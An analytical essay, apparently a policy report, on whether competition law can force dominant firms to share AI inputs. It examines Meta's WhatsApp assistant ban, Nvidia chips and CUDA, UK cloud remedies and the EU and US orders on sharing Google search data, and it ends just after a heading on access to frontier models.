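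The investment argument is much stronger where rivals would otherwise build something of their own, but how long they would take also matters. St Louis eventually built another bridge to escape the railway group's control. Work began in 1909, but the first trains did not cross until 1928. A company shut out of an important AI input might not survive a delay of even two years.

### Meta and rival assistants on WhatsApp

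European authorities got their first major chance to apply this law to AI assistants when Meta decided to ban rival assistants from WhatsApp. Meta owns WhatsApp and has its own assistant, Meta AI. It also runs the WhatsApp Business API, an interface that lets companies such as airlines exchange messages with their customers. OpenAI and smaller developers used it to offer their assistants, so people could message ChatGPT in the app where they messaged their friends. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban rival general-purpose assistants from the interface, starting on 15 January 2026.

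Italy's competition authority had already begun investigating Meta in July 2025 for adding Meta AI to WhatsApp without users asking for it, according to escadas, in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. It added the ban to the case in November and in December imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. The Commission opened its own case the same month. Its formal charges in February covered the rest of the European Economic Area, according to a release republished by EACCNY, and it later extended them to Italy.

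Meta let the other assistants back onto WhatsApp on 4 March 2026 for a fee. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) treats the fee as equivalent to the ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, when access was free. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation or June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission could fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover.

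To impose interim measures, the Commission must show an apparent breach of the law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had used this power only once before under the current rules, against the chip company Broadcom in 2019. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, defended using it here. Her main concern in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026) is that the market could tip before the investigation ends. The order came less than eight months after Meta announced its policy, whereas in the Android Auto case more than six years passed between the start of the Italian investigation and the final ruling.

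Meta says people can find AI assistants in app stores, on websites and on their devices, so WhatsApp is not an important route to them (quoted in Total Telecom's *Let third-party AI assistants access WhatsApp, EU tells Meta*). This would be a strong defence under *Bronner*. OpenAI said more than 50 million people used ChatGPT on WhatsApp before the ban, which was a small part of its total audience. ChatGPT can survive without WhatsApp, but Luzia, a Spanish assistant that started there, may find that harder.

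But Meta may not be able to rely on *Bronner*. The Commission describes the Business API as infrastructure that Meta developed for other companies and had previously opened to them, which closely follows the wording of *Android Auto*. Meta could answer that it built the interface for airlines and shops, not for competing assistants. Google had similarly admitted media and messaging apps but not charging apps, and it lost. In *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, the law firm Steptoe still expects the final decision to depend on whether access is indispensable. That test seems too demanding for an interface like this one, though the Commission will need to prove that exclusion could harm competition.

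Meta has a better argument about payment. It told the Associated Press that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). *Android Auto* allows a platform owner to charge a fair and proportionate fee, and conversations with an assistant could involve far more messages than a query about a flight. Free access makes sense as a temporary measure because it restores what Meta had chosen to offer. If the Commission eventually finds an abuse, a reasonable fee, which someone would have to calculate, might be a fairer permanent solution.

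The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. It rejected Meta's claims that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified the ban and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta had appealed to the General Court in August, says Slaughter and May, which is advising Meta. Both the appeal and the main investigation are still open. The *IMS Health* dispute offers Meta some encouragement. The Commission imposed interim measures in that case too, but the court suspended them within months in 2001, and the Commission later withdrew them.

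Meta is already a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, but Steptoe explains that none of the Act's duties fitted the case well. The Act's messaging interoperability rule helps competing messaging services but does not cover assistants that want to use a business interface. The older law was more useful here because the Commission did not need a rule written specifically for this problem.

### Four questions for any AI input

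The tests differ in their details, but they suggest four questions to ask when a company controls something its competitors want.

| Question | Evidence that would help | Answer for WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Is the holder dominant? | Market share, barriers to entry, and how easily customers can leave | Probably: the Commission's provisional view is that Meta has been dominant in consumer messaging since at least January 2023 |
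| Can competitors reproduce the input? | Existing substitutes, and whether a second version would pay at a similar scale | They would struggle to build another WhatsApp, but they can reach people in other ways |
| Can the holder share it? | Spare capacity, technical feasibility and a workable price | Yes, since Meta did so until January 2026 |
| Is the refusal justified? | Security risks, technical limits, and whether a milder measure would be enough | The Commission has provisionally rejected Meta's technical reasons, but Meta may be entitled to a fair fee |

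In the United States, a competitor could have all four questions answered in its favor and still lose, because the Supreme Court has never endorsed the doctrine. Its chances would improve if the company that controls the input had supplied it to the competitor before and then stopped. In the EU, the second question is decisive for an input that a company developed solely for its own use. If the company developed the input for others to use, a competitor can succeed even when substitutes exist, as long as the refusal could harm competition.

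The third question may divide AI inputs most sharply. A company keeps its data when it gives a competitor a copy, and a developer can sell access to a model without handing over the model itself. But a chip running a competitor's program can't run the owner's at the same time, so a court that orders a company to share scarce chips is also deciding whose work has to wait.

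## Could rivals win access to computing power?

To train a frontier model, a developer needs AI chips, software to program them, and a data centre with enough electricity to run them. At $2 an hour for each Nvidia H100 chip, renting as much compute as Anthropic was using in December 2025 would cost about $21 billion a year. A newcomer renting a tenth as much would still pay about $2.1 billion a year.

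Competition law could help a newcomer that has the money to buy computing power but can't find a willing supplier or is offered only bad terms. It won't fund the purchase. The answers to the four questions about dominance, substitutes, sharing and justification differ for chips, software and cloud capacity.

### Nvidia's chips

Nvidia is probably dominant in AI chips, though its share depends on whether a competition authority counts the chips that Google designs as part of the market. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide at least 60% of the world's AI computing power and Google's roughly 19%. Google mostly uses its chips itself or rents them out, so they are of little help to a company that wants to own its hardware. If an authority excluded them, Nvidia's share would rise to about three quarters.

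Other companies have made substitutes for Nvidia's chips, but it took them years. Google began designing its first AI chip in 2013 and was using it by 2015, but that chip could only run models, and its first chip for training them followed in 2017. Amazon bought a chip designer in 2015 and announced its first training chip in 2020. Both companies are enormous and still have to compete with Nvidia for manufacturing capacity. A start-up would struggle to develop a substitute. Under *Bronner*, however, the test is whether making a substitute would be economically viable at a scale like Nvidia's, and Google and Amazon have shown that it can be. A developer that asked a European court to order Nvidia to supply its chips because they were indispensable would probably lose.

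An AI developer that Nvidia refused to supply might not have to show that the chips were indispensable, because Nvidia designs them to sell and not solely for its own use. But Nvidia rarely has a reason to refuse a paying customer outright. It is more likely to attach conditions to its sales, which are easier to challenge than a plain refusal. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), an Ohio newspaper refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station, and the US Supreme Court found that it was trying to monopolise the market. Nvidia's conduct would be similar if it made cloud providers wait longer for its newest chips because they also bought from its competitor AMD.

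*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a US Department of Justice inquiry that began under President Biden and covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and the way it sells chips, including whether it put pressure on buyers. The inquiry was still open in mid-November, according to 杨 (2026), in *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查*. Nvidia also helps smaller cloud companies finance their purchases of its chips, which could expose it to an antitrust suit, according to LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026). This practice is hard to judge because the money brings new sellers into cloud computing but may also give them a reason not to buy other companies' chips.

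French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 during a wider inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a case about Nvidia itself. In July 2026 the official in charge said the investigation was nearly over but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). On 4 December the French competition authority also co-hosted a meeting of G7 competition authorities in Paris about the key inputs to AI (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*).

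China has gone further and imposed something close to a duty to supply. In 2020 Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment lets thousands of processors work together, and China's market regulator approved the deal on seven conditions. The five public conditions cover bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and the protection of information, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026). One required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers. The US government has since restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, so Nvidia may be unable to satisfy both governments. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law and said it would investigate further.

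The regulator kept the other two conditions secret. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said in December 2026 that Nvidia had won approval by agreeing not to move critical technology to the United States. Reuters could not establish whether this was one of the secret conditions (*Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval*, 2026). If Moolenaar is right, China used a competition review partly to serve its industrial policy, and other governments with a say over AI hardware may be tempted to do the same.

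American officials are also reportedly looking into Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs. Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use Arm's designs in the general-purpose processors that work alongside AI chips. In 2025 the chip company Qualcomm complained to authorities in the United States, the EU and South Korea that Arm was restricting access to its technology. Arm has licensed its designs widely for decades, so if it suddenly stopped, an American court might find the case similar to *Aspen Skiing*. But Intel and AMD sell processors based on a different design, and a licence from Arm would not give a newcomer the specialised chips that perform most of the computation in training.

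### Nvidia's software

CUDA is a better candidate for forced sharing than the chips themselves, because any number of people can use software at once. AMD offers a substitute called ROCm, and Google's chips run on different software altogether, but a developer that switches may have to rewrite and retune programs that its engineers spent years improving. Stanciuc notes that the French authority warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA in a 2024 study. The situation is a little like that in *IMS Health*, where drug companies had organised their work around one map of Germany and found it expensive to use another.

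An authority could order Nvidia to publish enough technical information for other chips to run programs written for CUDA, much as the Commission made Microsoft do for Windows, without making it give away CUDA's source code. It could also strike out a term in Nvidia's licence that restricts people from translating compiled CUDA programs to run on competitors' chips. The second remedy would be much easier to enforce, because nobody would have to check whether Nvidia's documents were complete.

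Nvidia has a respectable defence. It released CUDA in 2007, long before most customers wanted to train large models, and it could argue that nobody will take such a risk again if competitors can claim the results. Microsoft lost a similar argument because the court found it too vague, so Nvidia would need evidence about particular investments. I expect the licence term to be the hardest part to defend, since it limits what customers do with their own programs.

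Developers' dependence on CUDA may also shrink without court action. Anthropic already trains on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a large developer with good engineers can use chips from several makers. Smaller developers may soon have AI agents to do much of the work of rewriting their code. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the CMA expects coding agents to reduce the effort of moving between clouds, "at least to a degree". They should also make it easier to move between chips. In the meantime, opening CUDA would mostly help rival chipmakers. A new developer would benefit later, if those rivals could then sell it more chips.

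### Cloud capacity in the UK

AWS and Microsoft each take up to 40% of what British customers spend on cloud services. Neither reaches the 50% at which courts normally presume dominance, but the CMA can open a market investigation without proving that a company is dominant or has broken the law. It uses these investigations to find out why competition in a market works badly. The *Cloud services market investigation* ran from October 2023 to 31 July 2025, almost 22 months.

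The investigators found that both companies had significant market power and that customers hardly ever switched. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) gives two main reasons why customers stay. Providers' services work differently, so moving an application can mean rebuilding part of it, and providers charge "egress fees" when customers move data out. The investigators also found that Microsoft charged AWS and Google much more for some of its business software than it charged customers who ran the same software on Azure. A company that relies on Microsoft's database software may therefore pay more if it chooses another cloud, even if that cloud is cheaper to run.

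The investigators could have imposed remedies themselves, but they recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies strategic market status, because that newer regime would let it adjust its rules over time. On 25 March 2026, the CMA's board decided not to open cases on whether to grant that status for now. Doug Gurr, the chair and a former Amazon executive, took no part in the decision.

The board relied on promises from the two companies. Both agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch provider, for at least 180 days, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds at once. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, and to set up a process for competitors to request technical information. The board saw no real progress on Microsoft's software prices, which helped persuade it to open the separate case on business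 software.

By October, AWS and Microsoft had done much of what they promised. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both had dropped the switching fees and connected their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA asked them to go further by making it easier for customers to control who can log in to what across several clouds, and to move whole systems between providers. *Business software and cloud services* (CMA, 2026) states that the regulator began collecting technical evidence on these subjects on 19 November. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation.

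Critics object that the promises lack legal force. Macfarlanes points out that other companies have no formal right to take part in these talks, that there is no statutory procedure for enforcing the promises, and that the CMA can't quickly impose rules if they fail. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that voluntary arrangements "will not provide real impact" (*Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*).

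The CMA got results within seven months, much faster than a formal case would have, but the companies could stop cooperating. If the CMA then opened an investigation in May 2027 and took as long to produce a first rule as it did in the Google search case, British customers would wait until about April 2029. AWS and Azure must comply with the EU's gatekeeper rules by June 2027, so Britain may get some improvements anyway, as it did when the companies agreed to extend certain European standards to British customers.

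### Easier switching won't train a frontier model

These remedies should help a retailer or a hospital whose records are stuck in one company's cloud, but they would do very little for a new frontier developer. Moving a petabyte of data, far more than the text in a typical training set, costs about $50,000 at five cents a gigabyte. For a developer spending $2.1 billion a year on compute, dropping that fee would save about 0.002% of the bill.

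A new developer needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, with fast connections between them, for months at a time. To help, an order would have to make a cloud provider offer that capacity at a predictable price. It might also have to stop a provider with its own AI lab from keeping all the newest chips for itself. Nothing that AWS and Microsoft have promised the CMA goes that far.

A court would hesitate to make such an order under the essential facilities doctrine, because the developer could go to Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX or several others. It could also build its own data centre, though the time this takes varies widely. In 2024 xAI, now part of SpaceX, said it had set up 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. In Britain, Microsoft withdrew from a deal to be the main customer of a planned data centre in Essex after its developer, Nscale, learned that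 the site can't connect to the power grid until the 2030s, according to Telecompaper's *UK Weekly* (2026). A grid connection is harder to get than chips, and competition law can do little about that.

### Who would have to wait?

An access duty works best when the owner has spare capacity. Suppose a cloud provider has rented out all 100,000 of its AI chips and can't add more for a year, and a new developer asks for 25,000. If an authority orders the provider to serve the newcomer, at least one existing customer must get less, and the authority has to choose a rule for deciding which.

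| Customer | Chips wanted | Most it would pay per chip-hour | First come, first served | Pro rata | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established frontier developer | 50,000 | $4.00 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Bank | 30,000 | $3.00 | 30,000 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| Medical researchers | 20,000 | $2.20 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 0 |
| New developer | 25,000 | $2.50 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Allocating computing power first come, first served is simple and doesn't disrupt existing customers' plans. But a newcomer gets none until an existing customer's contract ends, and an established developer can prevent even that by signing a long contract.

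Under the pro rata rule, each company gets 80% of the chips it asked for. The newcomer can start work, but a training run that would have taken the established developer three months now takes almost four. The rule also rewards exaggeration. If the newcomer claimed to need 33,333 chips while everyone else told the truth, it would get the 25,000 it wanted. The others would soon exaggerate too, so the authority would have to check how many chips each company could actually use.

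The auction allocates chips to the highest bidders. If every winner pays the highest losing bid, the price is $2.50, because the newcomer would have paid that for the 5,000 chips it didn't get. The medical researchers get no chips, however valuable their work is to patients. The provider's income rises from $200,000 to $250,000 an hour, even though its market power was the reason for the order. The established developer could also shut the newcomer out by bidding a little over $2.50 for 20,000 chips it doesn't need. That would cost it about $438 million a year, less than 1% of what OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026.

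European law tends to favour existing customers when supplies are short. During the 1973 oil crisis, BP's Dutch business cut deliveries to ABG, an occasional buyer, much more sharply than deliveries to its regular customers. The European Commission found that this was an abuse, but the Court of Justice annulled the decision in 1978 because a supplier could put its regular customers first during a shortage. A cloud provider could cite this case against a newcomer that had never rented chips from it.

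A better rule might apply only to new capacity. European airports face a similar problem with take-off and landing slots, and EU rules give new entrants first claim on half of the slots that become available. If the cloud provider had to do the same with new chips, the newcomer in the example would get its 25,000 once the provider had installed another 50,000. Existing customers would keep the chips they were already using but get a smaller share of the new ones. The authority would still have to decide who counts as a newcomer and stop newcomers from renting their chips straight back to the established developer. It would also be assuming that another frontier developer is worth having, which some people concerned about safety would dispute.

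### Is the market opening up by itself?

Microsoft thinks rivals could win access to computing power, at least in cloud computing. Its *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) calls the cloud market "intensely competitive" and cites heavy investment by Amazon, Google, Oracle and newer companies. It also notes that Google grew faster than Amazon or Microsoft in the last quarter of 2025. Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying this, but Google's growing share of cloud spending and SpaceX's move into renting out chips support part of its claim.

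But most of the changes in market share have been among the largest companies. The combined share of the three largest cloud providers has barely fallen, and the five largest owners of AI compute have increased their share of it. Many of the newer cloud companies depend on Nvidia for chips, and some also depend on it for finance. In *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue that reforms have so far had little effect because they missed a bigger cause of lock-in, the way large providers bundle their products. They want lawmakers to address this bundling.

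Both sides can be right, because they have different customers in mind. A large developer like Anthropic can make Google and Amazon compete for its business and can also rent from SpaceX, so its position has improved. A hospital with ten years of records in Azure has gained much less, and the bundling that Hogg and Bulla describe is an obstacle for it.

A new frontier developer has more sellers to approach than it would have had in 2023, but larger customers may already have reserved the chips it needs. If contracts on the scale of Anthropic's, worth almost $900 billion, take up most of the chips due over the next few years, a newcomer might be unable to buy any, even if every supplier treated it fairly. An authority could challenge such a contract if it shut competitors out of a large part of the market, but the developer that signed it would reply that it needs the chips, and that providers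 would not build the data centres unless a customer had promised to pay for them.

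## Could rivals win access to data?

Unlike scarce chips, data can be used by several companies at once. Privacy is often the bigger obstacle to sharing it, since much of the most useful data is about people who never agreed to let another company have it.

AI developers want text from the public web, content licensed from publishers, records of what people search for and click on, and the history each user builds up with an assistant. The four questions about access have different answers for each kind of data.

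| | Is the holder dominant? | Can rivals reproduce it? | Can the holder share it? | Is there a good reason to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | No single holder | Yes, by crawling the web | Already public | Copyright |
| Licensed content | Rarely | Usually, or they can license something similar | Yes | Copyright |
| Search and click records | Google is | Not for rare searches | Yes, once anonymised | Privacy |
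| History with an assistant | Not clearly | Slowly, as the user starts again | Yes, if the user asks | Other people's privacy |

### Web text and licensed content

Competition law can do little to help a developer get web text. Common Crawl, a non-profit, gives away copies of billions of web pages, and any developer can run its own crawler. However, many websites now block AI crawlers. Few block Google's, because doing so would remove them from its search results, so Google can collect pages that its competitors can't. The UK's publisher requirement reduces this advantage by letting publishers keep their pages out of Google's AI, but it doesn't give other developers more text.

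A publisher can refuse to license its content, and a competitor would struggle to overturn the refusal. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that was building a legal research tool, asked to license material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Thomson Reuters said no because Ross was a competitor. Under *Magill*, a European court would ask whether the material was indispensable. The judgments themselves were public, and another company could have paid lawyers to write its own summaries of them, so Ross would probably have lost. (The two companies ended up fighting over copyright in an American court instead.)

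Exclusive licences are more worrying. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay about $60 million a year for access to Reddit posts, and OpenAI made its own deal with the site a few months later. If a large developer bought exclusive rights to many such sources, an authority could treat the contracts as foreclosure. Price alone is less of a barrier at the frontier. A $60 million licence is about 3% of the $2.1 billion a year that a newcomer might spend on compute, although a dozen would come to about a third.

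### What Google used to offer

Search records are the best candidate for forced sharing. In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, Ted explains their value with a search for "grand prix". Ted ignored the results, added the word "attack", left a chess website after a second and a half, and then spent over half a minute on a Reddit page. Google could learn from this that some people who type "grand prix" want a chess opening, not motor racing, and that the Reddit page helped more than the chess website. Google gets this kind of information from hundreds of millions of people every day.

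Google handles about 90% of European searches, but a competitor seeking access to its search records under the essential facilities doctrine might still lose. Google collected the records for its own use, so *Bronner* would probably apply, and a second search engine with as many users could collect similar records itself. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act avoids this argument by requiring a gatekeeper to share its search engine's ranking, query, click and view data with other search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, after anonymising any personal data.

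Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, the day before the duty applied. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes the terms. Google released each quarter's data three months after the quarter ended, so searches were on average about four and a half months old when competitors received them. Access lasted three years at most. The data showed where searches came from only by country.

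Google also left out a query unless at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. That rule removed over 99% of distinct queries and 42% of all searches, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Anonymizing Search* (2026). The second figure is lower because popular queries account for so many searches. Hardly any competitors wanted the remaining data.

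Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* (2026) gives the example of "best climbing gym Vienna 2026". Fewer than 30 people may ever type that exact query, so Google's rule could discard it, although it reveals almost nothing about who typed it. A small search engine needs Google's data for rare queries like this one, because its own users already type common ones, such as "weather Vienna", all the time. Ted reports that 15% of the queries Google receives each day are new.

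### What the Commission ordered in July 2026

The European Commission opened case DMA.100209 in January 2026 and issued its decision on 16 July, the same day as its decision on Android. It imposed no fine but specified how Google must comply, down to individual data fields.

| | Google's earlier offer | The Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rare queries | At least 30 users must have typed identical words | Each word or name must have appeared in searches by at least 50 users |
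| Freshness | About 4.5 months old on average | As fresh as Google's own data where technically feasible, but at least seven days old |
| Location | Country | Usually a region of 150,000 to 800,000 people |
| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years for each recipient |
| Price | Based on the data's value | Based on the cost of sharing |
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Included if they search the web |

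The climbing query should pass the new filter. At least 50 people have surely searched for each of "climbing", "gym" and "Vienna" in the past year, even if nobody else has combined them. The query is also short enough, at 29 characters. Google must remove the longest 5% of queries in each language, and the cutoff in English is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters. The filter would remove a search that contained an obscure person's full name or a parcel tracking number.

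Google must also remove account names, internet addresses and exact times. It may keep the location, device type and language only if at least 1,000 signed-in users share the same combination. If too few people search in English on tablets in Vienna, for instance, Google must replace "Vienna" with "Austria", and delete the record if even that group is too small. It can link up to three queries when someone is plainly refining a search, but must not share anyone's full search history.

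Besides protecting privacy, the seven-day delay and the five-year limit should encourage recipients to develop their own search technology, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. For the same reason, recipients may not use the data to copy Google's results systematically. These rules partly address Hovenkamp's worry that forced sharing makes competitors dependent, though a search engine that still needs the data after five years will struggle.

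Google can charge for the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. Recipients split the shared running costs equally, however many users they have. If those costs came to €10 million a year, five recipients would pay €2 million each. Google may add a margin for very large recipients but not for small and medium-sized ones. The equal split could still be expensive for a small search engine if few others sign up.

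AI chatbots qualify if they can search the web. The Commission included them because, if only traditional search engines received the data, Google's lead in search could give Gemini an advantage that ChatGPT and Claude couldn't match. A recipient must have had at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU over the past year. It must also have provided that service there for two years, unless it is a newer company with more than €50 million in investment. OpenAI should easily meet these conditions, but a talented new team with little money would not.

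Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* argues that the treatment of chatbots needs more explanation, but identifies a bigger problem with incentives. A patent owner who must license on fair terms usually still wants customers. Google would earn very little from selling this data and would strengthen its competitors, so it has an incentive to delay. Yet Google checks whether applicants are eligible, including whether a hostile foreign state controls them, and reports its own costs without an independent auditor. The Commission can reject Google's figures, but only if it knows something is wrong with them.

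Google set 16 November as the date it would start offering test samples, including 1,000 free rows. It must set its final price and start sharing the full dataset in January 2027. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google appealed to the EU's General Court on 29 September and asked it to suspend the order in the meantime.

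### Does the order protect people's privacy?

Google says the order would cause irreversible harm. Its competition director, Oliver Bethell, points out that people use search for their "most personal questions", such as medical worries (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*). Supposedly anonymous search records have exposed people before. In 2006 AOL published the search histories of about 650,000 users under code numbers instead of names, and journalists identified one woman from her searches within days.

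The AOL journalists could see everything that one person had searched for over three months. Under the Commission's method, they would see separate queries, with no way to tell that the person looking for a landscape gardener also had a sick dog. Someone could still give themselves away by typing a combination of ordinary words, such as "knee surgery ballet teacher Graz". A colleague might guess who typed it, but wouldn't learn what else that person had searched for.

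Recipients must also keep the data in a separate computing environment, delete it after 13 months, and never try to identify anyone. An independent auditor has to approve their arrangements before they receive the full dataset and then check them every year. A contract can't stop a determined thief, but a search company that misused the data would risk losing it.

Google said its own researchers had re-identified users in less than two hours under the Commission's April draft, but it didn't publish their methods. The Commission paid Ted to help design the anonymisation, so Ted isn't neutral. Ted says that Google mostly failed to confirm its guesses and ignored the contractual safeguards, but also that the Commission changed the draft where Google's tests showed too much risk. It raised the minimum group size from 50 users to 1,000 and removed all advertisements from the data. Google's objections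 seem to have improved the order, whatever its motives.

The harder disagreement is about how much anonymity the law requires. The Commission thinks the Act protects the person who typed a query, not the people named in it. On this reading, if Alice searches for a famous surgeon, the data must hide Alice's identity but can include the surgeon's name. *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* argues that the EU's general privacy law should set the standard, and expresses doubt that the order clearly meets it. In *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026), CIPL, a privacy think tank that supports sharing the data, also asks which standard should apply.

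MediaLaws' *Search data privacy and the limits of heuristics* criticised the April draft for relying on rules of thumb instead of a mathematical guarantee. That criticism still partly applies, because the 1,000-user rule covers location, device and language but not the words of the query. Ted replies that a formal guarantee against every possible attacker would make the data largely useless. Competitors most need the rarest searches, which are also the most likely to identify somebody, so any rule has to sacrifice some privacy or some usefulness.

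### The American order

An American judge ordered a similar remedy on different legal grounds. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share data with competitors. Because he had already ruled that Google broke the law, he didn't have to decide whether the data was an essential facility.

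Google must share some of the records of searches and clicks that it uses to rank results. It must also provide a single snapshot of part of its search index, its catalogue of the web. From that snapshot, a competitor would learn which pages exist, when Google last visited them and how likely they are to be spam, but not how Google judges their quality. Google must also sell competitors its search results for up to five years, so that they have something to show users while they build their own systems. The EU order covers neither the index nor the results.

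To qualify in the United States, a company must meet data security standards, accept audits, pose no threat to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete "in or with" general search. The words "or with" matter to AI developers because a chatbot can compete with a search engine without being one. A well-funded AI start-up could also qualify a year or more earlier than in Europe, because the American test is based on a company's plans, while the Commission requires existing users.

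Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to withhold the data during the appeal. The Justice Department and many of the states that had joined the case filed their own appeal in February. If the order survives, competitors could use American and European records together, though the EU's rule on separate computing environments would stop them from simply merging the two datasets.

### Search data won't train a frontier model

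The EU order bans recipients from using the data to train general-purpose AI models. A chatbot developer can use the data only to improve the part of its product that finds web pages. The ban probably does little harm to developers, because a list of short queries and clicked links shows what people want to know but contains few of the explanations, arguments and worked solutions that models learn to reason from.

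The data could still make an assistant noticeably better. When someone asks Claude whether a small museum is open on a public holiday, even an excellent model will give a bad answer if its search tool finds last year's opening hours. Google's records could show which page people found useful and which websites the tool should check more often. A newcomer with a good model and a poor search tool would benefit most.

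ICLE (2026), a research centre that favours light regulation, argues that extra data brings diminishing returns and that competitors also need good engineering. Mehta's judgment offers some support, noting that Google trained one of its newer ranking models on about a hundredth of the data used for earlier ones and got better results. But *Appendix E The role of data*, older research by the UK government's CMA, found that large volumes of search data are particularly useful for uncommon and new queries. Both can be true, because the third search for a climbing gym might improve results even if the millionth search for "weather Vienna" does not.

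The order may leave out some data that matters more to AI companies. In its *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), the Knight-Georgetown Institute complained that the April draft didn't make clear whether Google had to share people's prompts to Gemini and the answers. The final decision covers queries typed into Google Search. If people move their questions from the search box to an assistant, the shared data will cover less and less of what they ask.

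### Is data much of a barrier?

Anthropic is probably the best evidence that a lack of private data doesn't stop a company from reaching the frontier. It has never owned a search engine, a social network or a phone operating system, yet its models are among the best in the world. Developers can pay doctors and programmers to write examples, license specialised archives, or train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. They can also train on another model's outputs. Generating synthetic data takes compute, which companies can buy.

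However, the most valuable data may now come from a developer's own users. When a programmer accepts one suggestion from an AI agent and deletes the next, the developer learns something it could not have learned from a website. A company with more customers sees more of these decisions, can improve its product faster, and may then win more customers. Anthropic seems to value such data. In August 2025 it began asking ordinary users to let it train on their conversations and coding sessions, which it had not previously used for training by default.

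The strength of this cycle is unclear. OpenAI has had the most users since 2022 but hasn't moved far ahead of its competitors, which suggests that usage data alone doesn't determine who has the best model. Usage data may matter more in narrower products, such as tools for accountants, where few companies have any customers to learn from.

Forcing a developer to share its users' conversations would be very difficult. Several companies collect such data, so no single company's records look indispensable. The Commission's privacy method, which deletes records containing rare words, would also remove most long conversations. If one word in a hundred were rare enough to trigger deletion, and rare words turned up at random, about 95% of five-word searches would survive, but fewer than 1% of 500-word conversations would. An authority would have to allow more rare words, which would increase the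 privacy risk, or share almost nothing.

Letting users move their own history is much easier, because they can give permission themselves. Under EU and UK privacy law, people can already ask any company, dominant or not, for a reusable copy of personal data they have provided. That should include their conversations, but it may not include what an assistant has inferred about them, such as a note that they prefer short answers, because regulators distinguish data a person provides from data a company infers. A UK conduct requirement could make a designated company provide those inferences too.

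Users can also get round it simply by asking their old assistant to write down everything it remembers about them and pasting the result into a new one, which Anthropic and Google both encourage new users to do. This works for preferences and facts, but it doesn't transfer the assistant's connections to other services. Losing those connections may keep someone from switching even if they have a perfect copy of the data.

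## Could rivals win access to frontier models?

A company might want four things from a frontier developer. It might want ordinary paid access to a model, or access to one that the developer has released only to chosen partners. It might want to train its own model on the answers it gets. Or it might want the model weights, so that it could run and alter the model itself.

A developer can copy weights as easily as any other file, but it needs chips to answer each request. Sharing models therefore raises some of the problems of sharing data and some of those of sharing computing power.

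| | Is the developer dominant? | Can rivals find or build a substitute? | Can the developer share it? | Is there a good reason to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid access | Not at present | Yes, from other developers | Yes, if it has enough chips | Seldom, unless the customer is dangerous |
| A model for partners only | Not clearly | Often, after some months | Yes, with customers it has checked | Risk of misuse |
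| Training on its answers | Not at present | Partly, with open-weight models | Yes | Protecting its investment |
| The weights | Not at present | Partly, with open-weight models | Yes, but it can't take them back | Investment, theft and misuse |

### Ordinary paid access

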